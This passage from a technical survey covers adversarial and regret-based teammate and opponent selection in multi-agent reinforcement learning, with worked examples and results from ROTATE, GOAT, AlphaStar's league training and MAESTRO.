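$$\big(V^*(\pi) - V^L(\pi)\big) + \lambda V^*(\pi)$$

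The weight $\lambda$ guarantees a minimum level of competence:

$$V^*(\pi) \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest return that any teammate can reach with its best partner, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return the learner can get with any teammate. The adversary could choose a teammate with $V^* = R_{\max}$, which would give an objective value of at least $\lambda R_{\max}$ because regret is never negative. The teammate it chooses must give at least as high a value, so $(1+\lambda)V^* - V^L \ge \lambda R_{\max}$. Since $V^L$ can't be below $R_{\min}$, the bound follows.

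If the best team in a kitchen earns 240 points and the learner earns none with the worst teammate, $\lambda = 1$ guarantees a teammate that can earn at least 120 with some partner. To guarantee the earlier threshold of 50 points, $\lambda$ has to be at least 50/190, or about 0.26.

A large weight $\lambda$ makes the scenario degenerate in the game where one teammate action always earns 5 points and the other earns 1 point only if the learner plays A. Against a learner that plays B, the first action is worth $5\lambda$ to the adversary and the second $1+\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4, the adversary chooses the first action, and the learner gets a high score whatever it plays, so it learns nothing.

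The bonus also fails to stop sabotage in longer games. In the two-round game, the steady and conditional teammates can each earn 2 points with their best partner, so they receive the same bonus of $2\lambda$. The conditional teammate causes more regret for a learner that always plays B, so the adversary prefers it at every value of $\lambda$.

### Competence in every state the players reach

ROTATE's full objective measures regret and competence from states throughout the game, not only from the start. Let $p_L$ be the distribution of states the teammate reaches with the learner, $p_B$ the distribution it reaches with its best response, and $p$ an equal mixture of the two. If $R(s)$ is the learner's regret from state $s$ onward and $V^*(s)$ is the return the best possible partner could still earn there, the adversary maximises

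$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[R(s)] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_L}[V^*(s)] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_B}[V^*(s)]$$

The two-round game shows why this helps. The table averages over the start of each round, for a learner that always plays B.

| | Steady teammate | Conditional teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, states reached with the learner | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Regret, states reached with the best response | 1.5 | 2.0 |
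| Best return, states reached with the learner | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best return, states reached with the best response | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adversary's total | $3 + 1.5\lambda_1 + 1.5\lambda_2$ | $3.5 + 0.5\lambda_1 + 1.5\lambda_2$ |

After the learner opens with B, nobody can earn more than −1 with the conditional teammate, and the objective now penalizes the conditional teammate for this. The steady teammate becomes the better choice once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.5. $\lambda_2$ doesn't affect this comparison because the conditional teammate is fully competent with its best response.

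Wang and colleagues prove a second bound for this objective. With $\Lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}[V^*(s)] \ \ge\ \frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R^{\max}_{\mu} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R^{\min}_{U}$$

The left side is the teammate's average competence over the states it reaches. The distribution $\nu$ gives weight $(\lambda_1+1)/(\Lambda+2)$ to states reached with the learner and the remaining weight to states reached with the best response. $R^{\max}_{\mu}$ is the highest average competence any teammate could have when these two kinds of state are weighted in proportion to $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. $R^{\min}_{U}$ is the lowest average return any teammate could leave the learner when the two kinds are weighted equally. Raising $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by the same factor moves the guarantee from $R^{\min}_{U}$ towards $R^{\max}_{\mu}$.

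In the two-round game, these two quantities are 1.5 and −1.5. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the theorem guarantees an average of only 0. The conditional teammate's average is 1, so the theorem alone wouldn't exclude it until both weights exceeded 5. The adversary, however, already prefers the steady teammate at weights of 1. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, it also allows a teammate to be hopeless in some states if it is good enough in others.

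Applying the objective requires starting games partway through to measure how well the best response could do after the learner's mistakes. The program either resets the game to a stored position or lets the learner play for a random number of steps before the best response takes over. The best response also trains from these positions. This resembles mixed play, but the starting positions come from games with the learner instead of from a mixture of two partners.

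### How ROTATE uses its teammates

ROTATE alternates between two phases. It first freezes the learner and trains a new teammate and that teammate's best response from scratch. It then adds the teammate to a store and trains the learner with teammates drawn uniformly from the store.

Wang and colleagues sample stored teammates uniformly because favoring the worst ones could leave the learner stuck on irreducible regret, such as a clash between two conventions. They also expect that always training on current weaknesses could make the learner forget older skills and cycle between conventions. Uniform sampling still leaves some adversarial pressure, since the generator can recreate any convention the learner hasn't mastered. In an experiment without the store, the learner did worse on five of six tasks.

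A five-round game with three actions, heads, tails and sabotage, was used to measure sabotage directly. Two players earn 1 point each when both choose heads or both choose tails, and nothing when one chooses heads and the other tails. If either chooses sabotage, both lose a point and the game ends. Four combinations of heads and tails can occur in each round, so there are $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341$ situations in which play can continue. A teammate trained on plain regret from the start of the game chose sabotage almost with certainty in over a third of them. ROTATE's teammate had a near-zero probability of choosing it in all 341.

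They then varied the competence weights from 0 to 5. With regret measured only from the start, the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21 at $\lambda = 5$. With ROTATE's objective, $\lambda_1 = 3$ eliminated sabotage even when $\lambda_2$ was zero, whereas $\lambda_2 = 5$ alone left the probability of sabotage at 0.08. The stronger effect of $\lambda_1$ fits the two-round calculation.

### Results with unfamiliar teammates

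The main comparison covered five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. For each task, Wang and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 competent test teammates, some trained and some written by hand. Every method had the same number of training steps and six runs. The first row of the table gives the average percentage of apples collected, and the other rows give average points.

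| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Return-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

ROTATE had the highest average on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. In that kitchen, each cook has everything needed to make soup alone, so a hostile teammate can't ruin the game, and training against one teaches useful independence. In Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination, where the agents depend on each other, the return-minimising method was the worst of the seven tested.

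ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi is small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In both kitchens, the confidence interval for the probability that a ROTATE run beats a CoMeDi run with a random test teammate included one half. When each method was paired with its least compatible test teammate, ROTATE had the best result on five of the six tasks. But in four of the kitchens, that result was only 34% to 47% of what the teammate's best partner could achieve, so ROTATE can still do poorly with an incompatible teammate.

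Results were similar when the partner was a program trained to imitate human players. No method did significantly better than ROTATE in any of the five kitchens, although CoMeDi had a slightly higher average in two. In Level-Based Foraging with four players, two of them learners, ROTATE scored 0.89 and CoMeDi 0.67. Another version limited how far the players could see. This makes it hard to swap partners partway through, because each has its own memory of the game. In that version, ROTATE scored 0.75 with ordinary memory networks and 0.89 when all the agents shared a learned estimate of the hidden state, compared with 0.70 for CoMeDi.

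The experiments support rewarding competence more strongly than they support measuring it throughout the game. When Wang and colleagues added the simpler competence bonus to regret from the start, scores rose on most tasks and the gap to ROTATE narrowed on four of the six. They conclude that this bonus was enough to reduce sabotage on these benchmarks. Replacing ROTATE's starting states with CoMeDi's mixed-play states lowered scores on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. These comparisons used three runs each.

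The most cooperative teammates weren't always the best to train with. Larger competence weights tended to raise the learner's score with its training teammates, but scores with new teammates peaked at intermediate weights in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, while higher weights worked better on the other three tasks. A trainer therefore has to tune the weights for each task, as with the variety bonus in PAIRED.

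Wang and colleagues also inspected the teammates in Counter Circuit and found seven recognisable ways of working, such as handing onions over the counter or always moving clockwise, and no blocking or hoarding. To look for handshakes, they made each teammate's best response act randomly part of the time. If a teammate were waiting for a signal, the random moves should make the score drop suddenly, but the average score declined smoothly, from 140.6 without random moves to 136.0 with 20% and 102.3 with 50%. However, an average over all the teammates could hide sudden drops in the scores with a few of them.

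Two of the 30 teammates in Level-Based Foraging had collapsed into doing nothing and scored zero with every partner. The objective provided no incentive for this, so the likely cause is failed training. Uniform sampling would still select them for about one game in fifteen once the store was full.

Regret also remains difficult to estimate. For five teammates in Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues trained new best responses for twice as long. The new scores differed from the originals by −29 to +23 points, with an average difference of about 1. The differences showed no consistent bias, but the largest were about the size of the regret itself, which typically peaked between 25 and 50 points.

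### Searching among plausible partners

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* stops the adversary from controlling the teammate's behaviour. Its method, GOAT, records 100,000 games among a varied population of simulated cooks. A variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model, learns to compress a game into 16 numbers and to reproduce the player's actions from them. GOAT then freezes the model, and any choice of 16 numbers produces a partner.

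The adversary only picks the numbers that determine the partner. In each round, the program pairs that partner once with a copy of the partner and once with the learner, and takes the difference between the two scores as regret. The adversary trains to increase this difference and the learner to reduce it. A penalty keeps the adversary from straying too far from the numbers the model saw in training.

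Forty people then played with GOAT and five other agents in two kitchens. In Multi-Strategy Counter, where players choose between onion and tomato soups, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of the two strongest alternatives, perhaps because all three were close to the maximum. The direction of the first result is clear, but some reported p-values, as low as $10^{-180}$, are far smaller than a comparison of 40 players would normally produce. The test may have treated many observations from the same player as independent.

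A further experiment separated the effect of the generative model from that of regret. It used the same frozen model, but the adversary minimised the learner's return and kept choosing partners from one small region of the 16 numbers. One of these partners stood still in a corner. When paired with a program that imitated people, the learner trained this way did worse than GOAT. The model could produce a useless partner even though it was trained only on cooperative games, so plausibility alone doesn't prevent low-scoring partners from dominating training.

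GOAT avoids the idle cook because two idle cooks score zero together, so the adversary gains no regret by choosing one. This is also a limitation, because the learner would miss useful practice with any partner who does badly with a copy of itself but could do well with someone else. In the two-room kitchen, the idle cook's best partner could earn 100 points by working alone, and the half-trained learner earned only 20. The true regret was 80, but GOAT would estimate it as $0 - 20 = -20$.

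The search also can't reach partners unlike those in the recorded games. *PopGen* (2026) shows how narrow a simulated population can be. In its cooking game, partners from self-play and from fictitious co-play, a common way of building such populations, mostly fetched onions. Learners trained with them scored zero with their worst unfamiliar partner. A learner trained on *PopGen*'s more varied population handled the plates when its partner fetched onions, and cooked when its partner handled the plates. A generative model trained on games between onion-fetchers would probably give an adversary few other kinds of partner to choose from.

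### What each restriction permits

The rationality requirement allows the conditional teammate, which sabotages play only in states that its best partner never visits. ROTATE's objective steers the adversary away from this behavior if $\lambda_1$ is large enough.

The formal requirement has a second gap, which is that it can admit partners who always sabotage. If a partner blocks the doorway throughout, every teammate earns zero with it, so every policy is a best response to that partner, including blocking the doorway throughout. Likewise, in the five-round heads-and-tails game, choosing sabotage is a best response to a partner who always chooses it. The constraint removed E in the smaller game only because the learner's role had no sabotage action.

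Rational policy gradient is stricter in practice than this definition. A manipulator that blocks the doorway gives the teammate the same score whatever the teammate does, so the teammate has no incentive to learn to block. Partner-play also gives the teammate practice at cooperating in the states the learner reaches. A stricter definition could require a best response to a partner that takes every available action at least occasionally. This would exclude both the conditional teammate and the permanent blocker, because sabotage would sometimes lower their scores.

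Competence and rationality also differ in whether they rule out the spiteful match. A competence threshold of 0.9 or lower allows it. With the simple bonus and a learner that always plays B, the adversary keeps choosing the spiteful match until $\lambda$ exceeds 9. The rationality requirement rules out the match outright, but in the game where the other action always earns 5, it also rules out the only instructive action.

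These differences matter less if real training rarely produces such cases, and the experiments don't settle how often it does. Lauffer et al. and Wang et al. both compared their methods with CoMeDi in the Cramped Room kitchen. CoMeDi's agents blocked strangers from the plates in Lauffer et al.'s study, but in Wang et al.'s, training with CoMeDi's teammates produced the second-best learner in that kitchen. The two studies trained and tested their agents differently, so sabotage may depend on the settings, or a learner may still benefit from teammates who sabotage only some of their games.

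Wang and colleagues did not include rational policy gradient or GOAT in their main comparison. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes ROTATE and CoMeDi in a common benchmark. Adding rational policy gradient and GOAT to it would allow a comparison with the same test teammates and training budget.

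## Does the same failure occur in competitive games?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who lowers the learner's score raises its own by the same amount, so it is playing well. If the game also treats both sides alike, no opponent can make every policy lose. Degenerate scenarios return when the sides or the map are unequal. Training can also stall when an opponent is beatable but much too strong for the learner's current level.

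### An opponent who plays to win

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's return is the negative of the learner's, so an opponent that minimises the learner's return is playing a best response to the learner. It therefore automatically satisfies the rationality constraint on adversarial teammates, which requires a best response to at least one possible partner. Lauffer and colleagues point out that adversarial training in zero-sum games is the same with or without the constraint.

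The policy with the highest worst-case return is also the game's usual solution. It forms a Nash equilibrium with the opponent's best strategy, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this policy chooses each move a third of the time. It breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game. Worst-case training therefore still produces cautious play against weak opponents, but this caution doesn't stop the learner from improving.

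A symmetric game gives a stronger guarantee. Count a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. (The two scores now add up to 1 instead of 0, which changes nothing in the argument.) Two players who follow the same policy each expect 1/2, so against any opponent $o$ the learner could expect 1/2 by adopting that opponent's policy:

$$\max_\pi U(\pi,o)\ \ge\ U(o,o) = \tfrac12$$

Whenever an opponent holds the learner's score below 1/2, another policy would do better against that opponent. Therefore, as long as the learner has a losing record against at least one opponent, an adversary rewarded for low scores will choose opponents the learner can learn from.

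Degenerate opponents do exist in symmetric games. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who plays uniformly at random gives every policy an expected score of exactly 1/2. But the adversary has no reason to choose this opponent while another can hold the learner below 1/2, and once none can, the learner has solved the game. Similarly, the kitchen partner who fixed every return at 7 didn't affect the solution because 7 was too high.

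### Unequal sides and unwinnable maps

The guarantee does not hold without symmetry. An example is the small game in which the learner plays A or B and its teammate plays C, D or E, with the teammate changed into an opponent who receives the negative of the learner's return. If the opponent plays E, the learner gets −1 whether it plays A or B. The rationality constraint removed E from the cooperative game, but it keeps E in the competitive version because E is the opponent's best move against every learner policy. The learner therefore loses every game and learns nothing.

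A map can have the same effect. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trained players for LaserTag, a grid game in which two players try to hit each other with a beam. The first to succeed earns 1, the other gets −1, and the game ends. If time runs out first, both get 0. The training program places walls and players at random, which sometimes seals the players off from each other, so every policy earns 0. An adversary that minimises the learner's return would not choose a sealed map if it could find one on which the learner usually loses. A map on which the opponent always gets the first shot would be more harmful, because it would fix the learner's return near −1.

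One remedy is to play every map twice with the sides swapped and average the two results. A map that always favours one side then gives each player a win and a loss, which average to 0. The map still wastes two games, but it no longer produces the low score that would lead the adversary to choose it. This works only if the learner can play both sides. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones carrying a net chase a target, and the two sides have different jobs. If the target could outrun the drones indefinitely, no policy for the drones would succeed.

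The contest between a learner and an adversary that chooses its scenarios is unequal in the same way. In *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments*, for example, the teacher and the student play a zero-sum game even though the tasks have no opponent. The teacher selects tasks and the student performs them, so the student can't secure an even score by copying the teacher.

### Opponents the learner never beats

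In a symmetric game, a beginner who plays only against an expert may lose every time. A better policy exists, but every game ends with the same score, so the beginner gets no signal about how to find it. A program that trains against a pool of opponents therefore needs a rule for choosing among them.

A widely used rule comes from AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), call it prioritised fictitious self-play. If $x_B$ is the learner's win rate against opponent $B$, the program selects $B$ with probability

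$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all opponents $C$ in the pool. The weighting function $f$ determines which opponents come up most. With three opponents, two choices of $f$ divide the games as follows:

| Learner's win rate | Share of games, $f = (1-x)^2$ | Share of games, $f = x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 10% | 39% | 26% |
| 50% | 12% | 74% |

The first function favours the hardest opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation of worst-case training. They made it the default because an agent trained to maximise its average win rate could ignore a rare strategy that beats it. They write the exponent as a free parameter. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source reimplementation, uses a value of 2, as do Samvelyan and colleagues in their comparison experiments.

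The second function, the learnability score, favours opponents about as strong as the learner. AlphaStar used it for struggling main agents and for a second type of agent, the main exploiter.

Main agents were meant to beat every opponent. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against frozen past players from the whole pool, and 15% against past exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat. Main exploiters only had to find weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind (2019) explains that a human player might ask friends to practise particular strategies for the same purpose.

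Each exploiter started as an imitation of human players and was reset to that state after adding a copy of itself to the pool. A fresh exploiter could therefore lose to the current main agents almost every time. If its chance of winning was below 20%, the program could match it with older versions of the main agents instead, weighting each version by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the exploiter's chance of beating it. The exploiter could then improve against beatable opponents before facing the current ones.

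After 44 days of training and almost 900 frozen players, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. That result reflects the whole system, including the human games it first learned from, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the weighting functions alone. Later work concentrated on the exploiters. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues trained exploiters with specific goals and report that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses.

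Favouring the hardest opponents is risky if one of them is impossible to beat. Suppose a pool contains one such opponent and ten beatable ones, and each opponent is weighted by $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against it. When the learner wins half its games against each of the ten, the unbeatable opponent gets 29% of all games. When the learner wins 90%, the share is 91%. As the learner improves, it trains more against the one opponent it can't learn from, as happened with the return-minimising adversary and the impossible scenario. The weighting $x(1-x)$ gives the unbeatable opponent no games, but it also gives none to a beatable opponent the learner has yet to defeat.

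Favouring hard opponents can work well when the learner can eventually beat every opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which the program weighted computer-controlled characters by $1-x$. After 20 rounds of 10 million training steps each, the learner won nearly every fight at each level. It finished the full game, which requires beating the characters in sequence, in over 60% of attempts.

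A weight of exactly zero causes a further problem, because the program stops collecting the results that could change that weight. Samvelyan and colleagues note that if the learner wins all its first games against an opponent, the hardest-first weighting never schedules that opponent again, so the program can't detect whether the learner later forgets how to beat it. They added a small constant to every probability to prevent this.

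*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) weights opponents by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate, with two safeguards. It chooses 10% of opponents uniformly, and it estimates the win rate as if the learner had already won one game and lost one. After 32 straight losses to an opponent, the estimate is 1/34, or about 3%, and that opponent keeps about a ninth of the weight of an evenly matched one.

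### Cycling is a different problem

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that practises against a copy of itself playing rock will switch to paper. Once the copy plays paper too, the learner switches to scissors, and then back to rock. The same can happen in any game where strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Cycling and degeneracy both prevent lasting progress, but for different reasons. With a degenerate distribution, the learner's updates shrink to nothing. In a cycle, the updates stay large, and each one improves the learner's results against its current opponent but undoes what the learner knew about an earlier one. Removing unwinnable scenarios therefore doesn't prevent cycling. A trainer can tell the two failures apart by testing the learner against its own past versions. A stalled learner does about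 as well against them as before, while a cycling learner beats its latest opponent but loses to an older one.

The standard remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the learner trains against a uniform mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium. The latest policy has no such guarantee and may still favour one move.

This remedy can bring back the problem of missing signal. Vinyals and colleagues found that it wasted many games on old versions that the learner beat almost every time. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that some past opponents are too strong to learn from. Weighting opponents by win rate is meant to keep old strategies in training with fewer uninformative games.

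In AlphaStar's experiments, plain self-play produced a high rating but more forgetting, measured by the agent's lowest win rate against its past versions. Current projects often train the agent against both its current policy and its past versions. *SkyNet* (2026), a program for the card game Skyjo, draws 70% of its self-play opponents from the current policy and 30% from a pool of past versions, to prevent collapse and oscillation.

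Old opponents don't always help, at least in short training runs. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared self-play against the current policy with self-play against saved versions in another card game. The table gives win rates against three simple programs:

| Training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
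| Saved past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |

The paper attributes this result to the pool diluting the learning signal, and suggests that the pool's variety might help with longer training. The differences are small, and none of the three tests measures forgetting. Training against the current policy also gave better results against Smart than training against Smart alone. This fits the idea that an opponent that improves along with the learner is easier to learn from than one that is strong from the start.

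### Choosing the map and the opponent together

When maps vary as well, the difficulty of an opponent depends on the map. An opponent who attacks head-on is most dangerous in an open space, while a defensive one is harder to beat among winding corridors. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a table of the learner's regret against three opponents on four maps:

| Opponent | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
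|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

An adversary that picks the map and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, chooses map 3 and opponent C. The learner's regret in that pairing is 0.4. The adversary misses the worst pairing, opponent A on map 1, where the regret is 0.6, because neither has the highest average regret.

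MAESTRO, the method named in the paper's title, looks for such pairs. It keeps a population of frozen past versions of the learner and stores a separate list of high-regret maps for each. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Find the opponent whose list contains the map with the highest regret, and usually select that opponent. Every other opponent keeps a small chance of selection. With ten opponents, the first gets 91% of the games and each of the others 1%.
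2. Half the time, take a map from that opponent's list, play on it and update the learner.
3. Otherwise, generate a random map, play on it without updating the learner, estimate the regret, and add the map to the list if the regret is high enough.

The opponents have to be frozen because a regret estimate becomes outdated if the opponent changes. They also have no incentive to sabotage, since each was trained to score well for itself and the adversary only selects among them.

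Sealed LaserTag maps should drop out because their true regret is zero, but their estimated regret can be higher. The estimate used in LaserTag is MaxMC, which is the best return so far on a map minus the learner's predicted return. The best return on a sealed map is 0, so the estimate is also 0 if the learner predicts 0. But the learner observes only a small area in front of it, which may not show that the map is sealed. If it predicts a return of −0.3, the estimate is 0.3, and the map could enter the list.

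Samvelyan and colleagues also prove a theorem about zero-sum games in which both players can see everything relevant. They conclude that if training reaches an equilibrium, the learner plays a Nash equilibrium on every map the adversary uses. The proof assumes that an opponent who maximises the learner's regret is also playing to win. This assumption holds if the best achievable return is the same against every opponent, but it can fail otherwise.

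The kitchen with routines A and B gives a counterexample if we treat its two cooperative partners as two moves of an opponent. An opponent who plays to win would limit the regret-trained policy to 5 points, while the Nash strategy, the policy with the highest worst-case return, guarantees 6.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six alternatives in LaserTag and a two-driver car-racing game. The alternatives combined two ways of choosing maps (random, or replay of high-regret maps) with three ways of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play, or hardest-first weighting). For each pair of methods, the trained agents played each other in 6,500 LaserTag games on 13 hand-designed maps and 2,625 races on 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO's agents had the highest average return in both games. They also had a higher average return than specialists trained only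 on the test map, across four LaserTag maps and three racetracks.

Another LaserTag experiment tested how opponents are chosen. Two versions of MAESTRO kept the separate lists of maps but picked opponents at random or by win rate. Over ten runs each, both learned more slowly and ended up less robust than the full method. Picking by win rate can overlook an opponent who is dangerous on only a few maps, because a win rate is an average over maps.

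MAESTRO selected different maps as the opponents improved. In LaserTag, wall density rose throughout training. The maps grew at first, then shrank once stronger opponents joined the population, because players on a small map meet sooner and more often.

The theorem doesn't cover the racing results, because the game isn't zero-sum. The first car to reach a section of track scores twice as much as the second, and two bad drivers can both score poorly. Early opponents were so weak in this game that Samvelyan and colleagues used plain self-play for the first 400 updates before adding past versions of the agent to the population.

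### Finding positions that a better player could save

An adversary can also look for weaknesses in a player that has finished training. If it searches for low scores, it can end up with hopeless positions here too, such as a football match that starts with the ball about to cross the player's own goal line. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, instead searched for positions with high regret for TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to control a team in simulated eleven-a-side football.

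To estimate how well another player could do, Samvelyan used 51 reference players, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs supplied with the game. From each starting position, the reference player and TiZero each played against the current TiZero. A result was 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for neither. Regret was the reference player's result minus TiZero's, so a position where both did equally badly had zero regret. The program grouped positions by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball was in and, for each area and reference player, kept the position with the highest regret. It then made small random changes to the stored positions to look for ones with higher regret.

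The average regret on random positions was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than the reference players. The search still found positions all over the pitch where a weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero sometimes failed to score from close to the opponent's goal, mishandled the offside rule or scored own goals.

Each regret estimate came from only four repetitions, so some positions may have been stored by chance. If TiZero and a reference player each score in 20% of games from a position and never concede, the true regret is zero. The estimate will still be at least 0.5 about 9% of the time. Because the program keeps the highest estimate in each area, it tends to keep these overestimates. Replaying the stored positions many more times would show which ones are real weaknesses.
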